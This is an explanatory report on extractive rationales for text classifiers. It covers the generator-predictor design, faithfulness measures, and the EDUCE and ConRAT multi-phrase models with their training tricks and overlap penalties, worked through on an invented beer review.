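# Explaining a text classifier's decision with several distinct phrases

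## Why one highlighted passage may not explain a decision

A text classifier is a model that assigns a label to a text, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "positive" or "negative" for a product review. Most classifiers today are neural networks. They compute the label using millions of learned numbers, and a person can tell very little from those numbers about why a text got its label. A common remedy is to have the model highlight part of the text. Researchers call that part a rationale when it explains the prediction and the model computes the prediction from it.

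An invented beer review reads: "Pours a beautiful deep amber with a thick, creamy head. Smells faintly of caramel. The taste is thin and sour, with a stale finish. I would not buy it again." A classifier that labels this review negative might highlight "thin and sour, with a stale finish". That choice is reasonable, but it leaves out the praise for the beer's look, so a reader cannot tell whether that praise affected the model's decision.

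### Selecting words, then predicting from them

The basic scheme comes from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). They wanted rationales to be short, preferably made up of phrases, and sufficient, meaning that they lead to nearly the same prediction as the whole text. In their model, a generator reads the full review and gives each word a probability of selection. It then randomly draws a mask from those probabilities, with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for each of the others. A predictor, which Lei and colleagues call the encoder, computes the label from the selected words alone.

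The training data contain reviews and ratings but no hints about which words to select. Both parts learn together by lowering a single cost. For a review x with rating y and a mask z, it is

cost = (prediction from selected words − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The squared term is the prediction error. The λ₁ term counts the selected words, which keeps the rationale short. The λ₂ term counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, which favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their tests of rationale quality. A new phrase in the middle of a text adds two switches, so at that setting it adds the same penalty as selecting four more words.

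A review of 145 words, about the average length in the data, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks. That is far too many to try, so the training procedure draws a few, computes the loss for each, and adjusts the generator to favour those with low loss. Newer versions often avoid this procedure. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, use BERT, a pretrained language model, for both the generator and the predictor. The predictor receives only zeros and ones, but training updates the generator as if the selection had been gradual. Dai and Goebel describe the remaining difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the generator needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs useful words to become competent.

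The extractor and the classifier can also be trained separately. *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one model learns to extract sentences and a separate classifier then makes the prediction. In one variant, the classifier uses only the extracted sentences.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

In the generator and predictor scheme, the explanation is built into the prediction because the predictor receives only the selected words. Post-hoc methods instead take a finished classifier and estimate which words mattered, for instance by deleting words and recording how the output changes. They are convenient because they need no special model, but Dai and Goebel object that the words these methods mark may not be the ones that drove the prediction.

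In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers often confuse. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, usually measured by how well it agrees with what they would have selected themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim researchers have to verify like any other.

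The warning applies here because the generator processes the whole review, even though the predictor does not. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme case. A generator could select one comma in every negative text and one full stop in every positive text, and the predictor would then label the texts accurately from punctuation. The highlighted comma would be what the predictor used, but a reader would learn nothing about the beer from it.

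An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the system reaches its answers.

Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model itself, without asking people. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for rationales, uses two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Suppose a classifier gives the invented review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and 0.85 when it sees only the taste phrase. The drop of 0.05 measures sufficiency, and a small drop is good. When only the taste phrase is removed, the probability falls to 0.40. That drop of 0.50 measures comprehensiveness, and a large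 drop is good. If the probability had fallen only to 0.88, the phrase would still be sufficient, but the rest of the review would support the label almost as well as the full review does, and a single highlight would not show this.

An explanation can score well on these measures without being plausible. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) applied two post-hoc methods to a classifier that predicts whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The faithfulness scores were strong, but the highlighted reasons differed substantially from those of legal experts. The expert part of the study covered only ten cases, so it is better evidence that an explanation can be faithful without being plausible than of how often this happens.

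### The case for several phrases, and for one

A single passage may not explain a rating that combines several opinions. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, point out that a drinker may dislike a beer's taste but enjoy its feel, and might then write of "stale hops, but a velvety body". An overall rating balances such judgements, so Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, argue that one overall selection cannot be a complete explanation. A real review in their paper calls a beer very pleasant but "marked down a bit for its mediocre finish", and neither half alone accounts for the rating. Chang and colleagues similarly object that a single selection lumps pros and cons together. In law, Namazov and colleagues altered one of their methods to return several rationales per case because a court can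 rarely decide on the basis of one.

The original scheme lets the mask cover more than one phrase, although many later models force a single unbroken passage. A generator can select both "beautiful deep amber" and "thin and sour", which increases the λ₂ penalty. But the predictor processes all the selected words together, so its output does not show which phrase belongs to which topic or how far each one moved the label. A reader who saw both highlights would still not know whether the beer's look had counted in its favour. To show that, a model has to keep the phrases separate and compute something from each.

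One short phrase is quicker to read and check than several, and it may be enough to predict the label. Lei and colleagues found that predictions from a small share of the words came close to predictions from the full text. In the invented review, "I would not buy it again" is enough to show that the label is negative, so a model trained only for accuracy can get it right without using the other sentences. However, that sentence gives the verdict without the reasons for it. Someone checking whether "negative" is the right label needs nothing more, but a brewer who wants to know what went wrong also needs the sentence about taste.

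A highlighted passage can also be too short to help a reader. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* that readers who saw only a tenth of a film review guessed its label no better from the model's rationale than from randomly chosen words. That result concerns length, which complicates any comparison between one phrase and several. Five ten-word phrases contain five times as much text as one, so readers might do better with them only because they have read more. A fair test would show readers the same number of words in both cases. No study found so far has directly tested whether several jointly chosen phrases help a reader more than a single passage.

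### Three meanings of "several rationales"

Research papers use the idea of several rationales for three quite different things.

A classifier can base one label on several phrases. For example, it can select one phrase about look, another about smell and another about taste, then compute the overall label from all of them. ConRAT, by Antognini and Faltings, works this way, as does the earlier EDUCE, by Diane Bouchacourt and Ludovic Denoyer. The rest of this report covers models of this kind.

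A model can also select one phrase for each of several labels. If reviewers rate look and taste separately, a look phrase can explain the look rating and a taste phrase the taste rating. The Multi-Target Masker in *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (Antognini, Musat and Faltings, 2019) works this way. The result can look just like ConRAT's, with a differently coloured passage for each topic. But no label depends on two topics' passages at once, so the highlights don't show how a model weighs one topic against another. A related method by Chang and colleagues selects one set of evidence for "positive" and another for "negative" from the same review.

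Finally, several selections can be alternatives, each sufficient alone. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, call them sufficient input subsets. Suppose a finished classifier computes a score f and decides "positive" whenever f reaches a threshold τ. Carter and colleagues look for non-overlapping sets of words S₁, …, S_K that meet three conditions:

- each set keeps the score at τ or above when the procedure masks all the other words;
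- no smaller part of a set would do the same;
- the words outside all the sets no longer reach τ.

Checking every combination of words would take too long, so the procedure uses an approximation. It masks words one at a time, always choosing the word whose removal lowers the score least. Then it restores words in reverse order until the score reaches τ again. The restored words form one subset, which the procedure sets aside before repeating the search on the rest of the text. In one beer review that a classifier had judged positive for aroma, it found three separate subsets, any of which would have produced the same decision.

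Two idealised cases from the same paper show how phrases that are each sufficient differ from phrases used jointly. If the score is the maximum of several parts, any one part is enough, and the procedure returns a separate subset for each. If the score is the minimum, every part has to be strong, and the procedure returns a single subset containing them all. A model that adds up contributions from its phrases can behave either way, depending on the review. Three phrases from such a model are therefore not three independent justifications. One may have been enough to produce the decision, all three may have been necessary, or one may have counted against the label.

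### The beer reviews and how researchers score a selection

Much of the evidence on these models comes from one collection of 1,586,259 beer reviews, which McAuley and colleagues gathered from the website BeerAdvocate. Each review has an overall rating and ratings for four aspects: look, smell, taste and feel (many papers call these appearance, aroma, taste and palate).

For a small part of the collection, people also labelled each sentence with the aspect it discusses. Anonymous crowd workers tried first, but they agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 30% of the time. McAuley and colleagues then hired two people who could answer questions about beer, and these two agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). Later papers use 994 of the annotated reviews. Because the labels don't record whether a sentence influenced the reviewer's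 overall rating, a model that matches them has found sentences on the right topic but not necessarily the reason for the rating.

The ratings are also correlated, with Lei and colleagues reporting an average correlation of 63.5% between pairs of ratings and 79.1% between taste and overall. People who enjoy a beer's taste tend to praise its look too, so a model trained to predict the taste rating can do well by selecting words about the look. To avoid this, Lei and colleagues tried to predict each aspect's rating from the other four and kept the reviews where that prediction was most wrong, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste because it was still too closely correlated with the overall rating. Antognini and Faltings did not filter the reviews this way, which makes their task harder and closer to real reviews, and scores from the two settings are not comparable.

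The usual scores are precision, recall and F1, computed by counting words. Precision is the share of the selected words that people had marked. Recall is the share of the marked words that the model selected. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. In the invented review, suppose an annotator marks the whole taste sentence, which has ten words:

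| Selected text | Words selected | Of these, marked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sour, with a stale finish. I would not" | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 50% | 55.6% |
| "sour, with a stale finish" | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 66.7% |
| the whole review | 30 | 10 | 33.3% | 100% | 50% |

The middle row reflects how the beer reviews were annotated. People marked whole sentences, so a short phrase has low recall even when every word of it is on topic. Recall and F1 therefore depend heavily on how many words a model may select. Lei and colleagues reported only precision, which was 96.3% for look, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for feel, with selections covering 7% to 14% of the text.

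## How a model learns several phrases from one label

A model that explains a rating with several phrases has to learn from the rating alone which topics matter and where each review discusses them. EDUCE and ConRAT both start by giving the model a fixed number of slots, K, usually called concepts. Each concept selects one phrase in every document, and training should lead it to select phrases with a similar meaning each time. Concepts have no preset meaning, so people can name one "taste", for example, only after reading the phrases it selected in many documents.

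Limiting each concept to one unbroken phrase makes the search much smaller. A review of 145 words contains 1,116 phrases of three to ten words, so a computer could try them all for a single concept. But with five concepts, the label depends on all five phrases together, and there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ combinations. Both designs therefore still draw phrases at random during training and learn from the results.

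### EDUCE: a label from the concepts that are present

*EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019) starts from how a person might sort news articles. A reader notices the words "the government said", which suggest politics, and a phrase about retail sales recovering, which suggests the economy. The reader infers from both that the article is business news. EDUCE follows the same order in three steps.

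The model first selects a phrase for each concept. A recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, runs through the text forwards and backwards and produces a vector hₖ for each word that reflects the words around it. Learned weights γ turn each vector into a score for how well the word would serve as the start of the phrase. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

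p_start(k) = exp(γ_start · hₖ) / Σⱼ exp(γ_start · hⱼ)

The model draws a start word from these probabilities. It then uses a second set of weights to score every word as a possible last word, rules out any that would make the phrase shorter than three words or longer than ten, and draws the last word from the rest. The probability of a phrase is the probability of its first word times the probability of its last word given the first. Question-answering systems locate an answer in a passage in much the same way.

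The next step computes a presence score, a 0 or 1 for whether the concept occurs in this document. The model averages ready-made vectors for the words of the phrase into one vector s and computes

p(concept c is present) = σ(α_c · s_c)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α_c is a set of learned weights for that concept. It then draws the 0 or 1 with that probability. Without this step, a concept would count even in documents that never mention it, because every concept has to select something. In the news example, a third concept selects "a midsummer slump" but gets a presence score of 0.

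The model computes the label last, using only the zeros and ones. Each label has one weight per concept, and its total is the sum of its weights for the concepts that are present. Suppose the economy concept has a weight of 2.0 for Business and 0.2 for World, the politics concept has a weight of 0.3 for Business and 1.5 for World, and both have a weight of 0 for Sports and Science. With both concepts present, the totals are 2.3 for Business, 1.7 for World and 0 for the other two, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.57, 0.31, 0.06 and 0.06. If only the politics concept is present, World has the highest probability, 0.57, and Business falls to 0.17.

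This last step is simple enough to check completely. Bouchacourt and Denoyer's news experiments use ten concepts, which allow only 1,024 possible rows of zeros and ones, so a table could list the model's output for each. When no concept is present in a text, the model gives every label the same probability because the final classifier has no constant term.

### Why the selection is hard to train

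Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which computes how a small change in each learned number would change the loss, the measure of error that training tries to lower. Drawing a phrase interrupts this calculation. A tiny change in a word's score usually leaves the selected phrase the same and occasionally replaces it with another, so the loss doesn't change smoothly with the score.

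EDUCE deals with this by reinforcement learning, in the same spirit as the procedure of Lei and colleagues. The model draws a phrase for every concept, computes the loss L, and compares it with the average loss b. It then changes the selection weights in proportion to

−(L − b) × ∇ log p(selected phrases)

where ∇ log p is the direction that makes the same selection more likely. Suppose the average loss is 0.6. A selection with a loss of 0.2 becomes more likely, and one with a loss of 0.9 becomes less likely.

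This rule has a weakness because all the phrases share one loss. If the model draws an excellent taste phrase together with nine useless ones, the loss may be high, which makes the taste phrase less likely along with the others. Such errors cancel out over many draws, but that can take a long time. In *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) explain that this kind of estimate is correct on average but varies a great deal from draw to draw, and that the variance grows with the number of dimensions of the choice.

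Bouchacourt and Denoyer use reinforcement learning only to choose phrases. Their presence scores use a straight-through estimator, the shortcut described earlier, which treats a hard 0 or 1 as if it were gradual during training. ConRAT uses this kind of shortcut for the phrases as well.

### ConRAT: one start and a fixed number of words

ConRAT, short for Concept-based Rationalizer, has no stop word. Antognini and Faltings set a phrase length ℓ in advance, and the generator only has to choose where each phrase begins. It gives every position in the text a score for each concept and samples one start, t*ₖ, for concept k. In a text of T words, the mask is then

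Mₖ,ₜ = 1 if t*ₖ ≤ t ≤ min(t*ₖ + ℓ − 1, T), and 0 otherwise

In the invented beer review, "sour" is the twentieth word. If ℓ is 5 and the taste concept starts there, its mask has ones at words 20 to 24 and selects "sour, with a stale finish". The minimum in the formula matters only near the end of a text, where fewer than ℓ words may be left.

ConRAT samples the start using the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, which Jang and colleagues describe. It builds on an older method that adds a separate random number, g = −log(−log u), to the logarithm of each option's probability, where u is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and picks the option with the largest sum. This selects each option with exactly its original probability. All the randomness is in g, which doesn't depend on anything the model learns.

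Picking the largest sum is still an abrupt choice, so there is also a soft version, which divides the sums by a number τ, the temperature, and applies softmax. The table shows one draw for a taste concept with three possible start words, using invented probabilities and noise:

| Start word | Probability | Log of probability | Noise g | Sum | Hard choice | Soft, τ = 1 | Soft, τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
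| "thin" | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.20 | −0.31 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| "sour" | 0.3 | −1.20 | 1.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| "caramel" | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.50 | −2.80 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The model uses the hard choice to compute its prediction, so the phrase starts at "sour" and the predictor receives no other words for this concept. Training computes the gradient from the soft values, which change smoothly with the scores. A low temperature brings the soft values closer to the hard choice but makes the gradients noisier. Antognini and Faltings tried fairly high temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5.

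One more step links the start to the phrase. If yₜ is the soft value for starting at word t, the soft mask for that word is

yₜ + yₜ₋₁ + … + yₜ₋ℓ₊₁

because a word belongs to the phrase if the phrase starts there or at any of the ℓ − 1 words before it. During training, each possible start therefore gets credit or blame for all ℓ words that it would bring in.

Backpropagating through the mask gives the generator more information than reinforcement learning does. The mask multiplies each word's vector by 0 or 1, and backpropagation can estimate what would happen if a 0 became slightly larger, so the scores for "thin" can improve even though the phrase did not start there on this draw. Each concept also gets its own signal instead of sharing one loss. But the gradient estimates the effect of including a word slightly, while the real choice is to move the whole phrase. It is therefore biased,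 meaning it can be wrong even on average.

In practice the bias can be worth accepting. Jang and colleagues trained networks to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, with discrete choices inside the network. The straight-through version ended with a loss of 59.7, compared with 73.1 for the reinforcement-learning estimator (lower is better). A version that stayed soft throughout training did slightly better, at 59.0. But a soft selection would not work for explanations, because every word would influence the prediction a little, so the predictor would be using more than the highlighted phrase.

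Researchers are still working on this trade-off between bias and noise. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) compare several methods related to the straight-through estimator. ReinMax, from 2023, is less biased than the plain estimator but much noisier. In one of their tests, its gradients had a standard deviation of 7.4, compared with 2.7 for the plain estimator. Wang and Bui propose two variants that reduce this noise but add some bias. Their experiments trained variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct data, so they don't show whether the variants would help a phrase selector.

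### From phrases to a prediction

ConRAT also computes a presence score sₖ, either 0 or 1, for each concept. Its selector combines the words of the concept's phrase into one vector, weighting some words more than others, and turns that vector into a probability. It then samples the score with a two-option Gumbel-Softmax. The invented review never mentions how the beer feels in the mouth, so a feel concept might select "thick, creamy head" because no other phrase fits better. A score of 0 would keep that phrase out of the prediction.

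The training data contain no presence scores, so the selector learns them from their effect on the rating and from the other training terms. A review may therefore get a score of 0 for a topic it mentions, if the phrase about that topic does not help predict the label.

A second recurrent network then processes each phrase separately and produces a vector h′ₖ. From this the predictor computes a score for every label,

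Pₖ = W h′ₖ + b

and adds up the scores of the concepts that are present:

p(label) = softmax(Σₖ αₖ Pₖ sₖ)

The numbers W and b are the same for all concepts. Each concept has its own weight αₖ, which is the same for every document.

With only two labels, what counts is the score for "positive" minus the score for "negative". Suppose a reviewer quite likes a beer's look, loves its taste and complains about its finish, and three concepts select those passages:

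| Concept | Positive minus negative | Weight α | Contribution if present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look | +1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Taste | +2.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| Finish | −1.5 | 0.8 | −1.2 |

If the selector gives the finish concept a 0, the sum is 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.5. The probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + e⁻²·⁵), or about 0.92. If the finish concept is present, the sum is 1.3 and the probability is about 0.79, so the complaint lowers the model's confidence but does not change the label.

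The same table shows how much each of the other phrases matters. With the finish concept present, dropping the look phrase leaves a sum of 0.8 and a probability of 0.69. Dropping the taste phrase leaves a sum of −0.7, which lowers the probability to 0.33 and makes the label negative. The positive label therefore depended on the taste phrase, and the finish counted against it.

These figures describe the calculation after the model has selected its phrases. Deleting the taste passage from the review itself might give a different result, because the generator would then select another phrase in its place.

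A concept's contribution to a particular decision is the product αₖPₖ. Antognini and Faltings describe αₖ as the degree to which a concept contributes, but a concept with a large weight can still have little influence if its scores are close to zero. Pₖ also includes b, so every concept that is present adds a constant amount regardless of the words in its phrase.

Adding up contributions also limits what the model can express. The predictor processes each phrase separately, so one phrase cannot change the meaning of another. Suppose a reviewer writes "my friends call this the best beer in town" and, two sentences later, "my friends are wrong". If the two passages are in separate phrases, the predictor scores the first independently of the second. The generator can partly compensate because it processes the whole review and could leave out the first passage, but then the explanation doesn't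 show how the two passages are related.

ConRAT's learned presence scores do not always affect the final label. In most of their beer experiments, Antognini and Faltings trained ten concepts and kept the five that overlapped least with the others. They then predicted the label again with the presence score set to 1 for those five and 0 for the rest. The learned scores help during training, but afterwards each kept concept counts in every review, even those that do not mention its topic.

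### Learning from a teacher that reads the whole text

A "positive" label is a crude signal. It is the same for a review full of praise and for one that only just comes out in favour. Antognini and Faltings therefore add a second source of information, a technique known as knowledge distillation. They train a simple recurrent network, the teacher, on the same reviews, and let it use all the words. ConRAT then learns to match the teacher's output as well as the true label, through an extra term in the loss:

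λ_T × (teacher's prediction − ConRAT's prediction)²

They set λ_T to 0.5. The teacher plays a role only in training, so ConRAT still computes each prediction from its own phrases.

The worked example shows why a finer signal could help. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. If the true label is "positive", the loss is 0.08 when the finish concept is absent and 0.24 when it is present. Training on this review therefore rewards the model for leaving out the complaint, even though it is part of what the reviewer thought. In negative reviews, training rewards the model for including complaints about the finish, so the selector needs a rule that works for both kinds of review without access to the label.

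Suppose the teacher gives the same review a probability of 0.80. The extra term now favours including the complaint, since 0.79 is much closer to 0.80 than 0.92 is. But if the term compares probabilities, the difference is less than 0.01, far too small to outweigh the 0.16 in the other direction. The teacher would then have only a modest influence on any single review like this one.

ConRAT can also match the teacher's output without using the same parts of the text. Any phrases that lead to a similar number satisfy the extra term, even if the teacher based its 0.80 on a sentence that none of them covers.

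### What each explanation claims

EDUCE explains a label by listing which concepts are present and which are absent, and it predicts the label from that list. The highlighted phrases are the evidence for the entries. Changing "thin and sour" to "thin and bitter" would not change the label's probability if the presence scores and the other phrases stayed the same. In ConRAT, the same change would alter the phrase's score and could alter the label.

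EDUCE therefore has to build any judgement into the concepts themselves. A concept that means "the review discusses taste" would be of little use for predicting a rating, because both good and bad reviews discuss taste. The concept has to mean something like "the taste is good", and a bad taste needs a separate concept. In Bouchacourt and Denoyer's model for film reviews, for example, three of the ten concepts were often present in positive reviews and had phrases of mostly positive words, while another was often present in negative reviews and had phrases of mostly negative words. ConRAT can use one concept for both good and bad taste, since the words of the phrase determine whether it counts towards a high or a low rating.

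Which explanation is easier to understand depends on how clear the concepts are. Bouchacourt and Denoyer argue that ignoring the words makes the explanation simpler, and it does simplify the final step. But the reader has to know what "concept 4 is present" means, which requires looking at phrases from other documents. In their news model, concept 4 selected phrases about investment and finance, but they found concept 1 less clearly defined. A decision that depends on concept 1 would be hard to explain, even with simple arithmetic. A ConRAT phrase is easier to interpret on its own because the model scored the words themselves.

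Antognini and Faltings criticise EDUCE for poor overall performance and doubt that its concepts are interpretable. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected when a long text is reduced to ten zeros and ones. ConRAT avoids that bottleneck but gives up the short table that covers every possible case. Instead, a recurrent network turns each phrase into a score, and how it does so is hard to check. In both designs, a network that processes the whole text selects the phrases, and why it selects one over another is also hard to check.

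### Why ConRAT fixes the length of a phrase

A fixed length guarantees that the reader gets several consecutive words, which usually make some sense. The model also needs no penalties for selecting too many words or scattering them. The generator can't select a single comma as a secret signal, as in the extreme case that Chang and colleagues describe, but it could still signal through its choice of phrase.

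Because sentences vary in length, a phrase of fixed length can run into the next sentence or stop too early. With ℓ = 5, a smell concept that starts at "Smells" in the invented review selects "Smells faintly of caramel. The", because the sentence has only four words. A taste concept that starts at "thin" selects "thin and sour, with a" and misses the stale finish. The worst case is a phrase that starts at "buy" near the end of the review. It selects "buy it again" without the "not" before it, so both the reader and the predictor receive words that suggest the opposite of what the reviewer wrote.

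Such cuts also occur with real reviews. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (Antognini, 2022) reproduces the screen on which annotators judged phrases from ConRAT and four other models, all of which selected passages of fixed length. The phrase on the screen describes malt, hops and a bitter finish, then continues into the next sentence with "had this on tap". The extra words do no harm here, but they take up space without describing the beer's taste.

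Phrase length also determines how much a person has to read. Antognini and Faltings used phrases of 5, 10 and 20 words for beer reviews, which averaged 184 words in their sample. Five phrases of 5 words cover at most 14% of an average review, while five phrases of 20 words can cover up to 54%.

Antognini and Faltings tried a more flexible version of their model in early experiments. They let it learn a free mask for each concept, with penalties that encouraged unbroken phrases. They found the results much worse, though the footnote that reports this gives no scores, and they thought the model had too many constraints to satisfy with only the label as a strong signal. These trials do not rule out phrases of variable length, because a free mask is much harder to learn than a start and a stop word. EDUCE does learn phrases of three to ten words, although it relies on reinforcement learning and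 on an extra classifier that keeps its concepts distinct.

In his thesis a year later, Antognini suggested another cause. The generator and the predictor may have converged too early on a poor solution. If the generator selects weak phrases at first, the predictor learns to predict from those. Switching to better phrases, which the predictor has not learned to use, might then even raise the loss, so training does little to change the generator's selections. Antognini proposed first training the generator to find varied and meaningful passages, so that joint training would start with better selections.

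## How the phrases are kept from overlapping

Training on the label alone does little to make a model select different phrases. If "thin and sour" is the best clue that a review is negative, all five concepts can select it, and the reader sees the same highlight five times. EDUCE and ConRAT therefore add terms to the training loss that keep the concepts distinct. These terms can serve two goals: selecting phrases with no words in common and selecting phrases about different topics.

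Meeting one goal doesn't guarantee meeting the other. In the invented beer review, "beautiful deep amber" and "thick, creamy head" have no words in common, but both describe the beer's look. Phrases about different topics can also share words, as in a restaurant review quoted in *CAN* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2018): "I was highly disappointed by their service and food." The reviewer uses "disappointed" once for both topics. Because a phrase is an unbroken run of words, a phrase about the food that includes "disappointed" must also include "service".

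Li, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization*, measured the two kinds of difference separately in a model that translates Chinese into English. The model has several attention heads, each of which weights the words of a sentence in its own way and produces its own output vector. They added a penalty for heads that attend to the same words or, in another version, for heads with similar outputs. Higher scores mean that the heads differ more, and the maximum is 1:

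| Penalty added | Difference in words attended to | Difference in outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.007 | 0.881 |
| On the words attended to | 0.219 | 0.882 |
| On the outputs | 0.006 | 0.997 |

Each penalty increased the difference it targeted and left the other difference almost unchanged. Attention heads have unusual freedom because each one transforms the words with its own learned weights, so two heads can produce different outputs from the same words. The two goals may be more closely linked in a model that processes all its phrases with the same network.

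### Counting shared words

ConRAT's overlap penalty deals with shared words. Stack the K masks to form a matrix M, with one row per concept and one column per word. Multiplying M by its transpose gives a K × K matrix, MMᵀ, whose entry for concepts i and j is

Σₜ Mᵢ,ₜ Mⱼ,ₜ

Each product is 1 only if both concepts select word t, so the entry counts the words that the two phrases share. The diagonal compares each phrase with itself and therefore contains ℓ, the phrase length. Antognini and Faltings subtract ℓ from the diagonal, then square every entry and add up the squares:

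overlap penalty = ‖MMᵀ − ℓI‖²_F = 2 Σ (words shared by phrases i and j)²

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the squared Frobenius norm, ‖·‖²_F, is the sum of the squared entries. The last sum covers each pair of phrases once, and the factor of 2 accounts for each pair appearing twice in the matrix.

Suppose a text has twelve words and three concepts select three words each, starting at words 1, 2 and 9. The first two phrases share words 2 and 3, so the rows of MMᵀ are (3, 2, 0), (2, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Subtracting 3 from the diagonal leaves only the two 2s, and their squares add up to 8. Other starts give other penalties:

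| Start words | Words shared by first and second, second and third, first and third | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 4, 9 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 1, 1, 0 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 9 | 2, 0, 0 | 8 |
| 1, 1, 9 | 3, 0, 0 | 18 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 54 |

Each pair of identical phrases adds 18 to the penalty. Because overlaps are squared, one large overlap adds more than several small ones with the same total. For example, phrases starting at positions 1, 3 and 5 share two words in total, as do phrases starting at 1, 2 and 9, but the penalties are 4 and 8. When the phrases share no words, the penalty is 0, and moving them further apart has no effect. The only exception is a phrase that starts too close to the end of the text to contain three words. If it has two, it adds (2 − 3)² = 1.

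The penalty influences the generator through the soft values for each possible start. With starts at words 1, 2 and 9, the first concept's gradient is 8 for each of words 2, 3 and 4, which the second concept has selected, and 0 for every other word. Summing this gradient over the words each start would select gives 16 for a start at word 1, 24 at word 2, 16 at word 3, 8 at word 4, and 0 from word 5 onwards. Training therefore makes the later starts more likely. But the 0 at word 9 is misleading, because a phrase starting there would coincide with the third concept's phrase and raise the penalty from 8 to 18. This error is a simple case of the bias in straight-through training. It arises because the gradient describes small changes to the current selection, in which the first and third concepts' phrases share no words.

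The formula closely resembles one in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (Lin, Feng and colleagues, 2017). Their model produces several rows of attention weights over the words of a sentence, and the weights in each row sum to 1. To stop the rows from becoming alike, Lin and colleagues penalise ‖AAᵀ − I‖²_F, where A is the matrix of weights. The off-diagonal entries of AAᵀ measure overlap between rows, much as in ConRAT. Each diagonal entry is the sum of a row's squared weights, which reaches 1 only if a single word has all the weight. A row split evenly between "thin" and "sour" has a diagonal entry of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, which adds (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 to the penalty even if no other row uses those words.

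This penalty therefore also concentrates each row on few words, which Lin and colleagues wanted. They had considered the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, but found it unstable in training, and it would not have concentrated the rows. ConRAT does not need concentrated rows because its phrases have a fixed length, and subtracting ℓ instead of 1 removes that effect. Antognini and Faltings do not cite Lin and colleagues in the ConRAT paper, but they probably knew the formula, since their earlier paper with Musat cites that work.

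### Comparing the phrases' meanings

Phrases can avoid sharing words and still be irrelevant or repetitive. Antognini and Faltings therefore add a diversity penalty, which compares the vectors H₁, …, H_K that ConRAT's selector computes from the phrases:

diversity penalty = (1 / (K(K − 1))) Σ cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ), over all i ≠ j

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The penalty is the average cosine over all pairs of concepts. Suppose three concepts select "beautiful deep amber", "thick, creamy head" and "thin and sour". If the cosine is 0.9 for the two phrases about appearance and 0.2 and 0.1 for the other pairs, the penalty is 0.4. If the second concept moves to the sentence about smell and the 0.9 falls to 0.3 while the other cosines stay the same, the penalty falls to 0.2.

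Other researchers had already tried the same two ideas on attention models. *Low Rank Factorization for Compact Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) describes one penalty on attended positions and another on the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors. In the translation experiments, combining several penalties worked no better than the output penalty alone, possibly because the penalties gave the model overlapping guidance.

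The diversity penalty only weakly ensures that the phrases cover different topics, because the model learns the phrases' vectors too. It can lower the penalty by changing the vectors of the two phrases about look while still selecting those phrases. The vectors might also differ because one phrase is favourable and the other is not. The penalty compares phrases only within one review, so a concept could select taste in one review and smell in the next, as long as the other concepts selected something different each time. Any consistency across reviews has to come from other parts of the model, such as the learned weights that each concept uses to score the words of every review.

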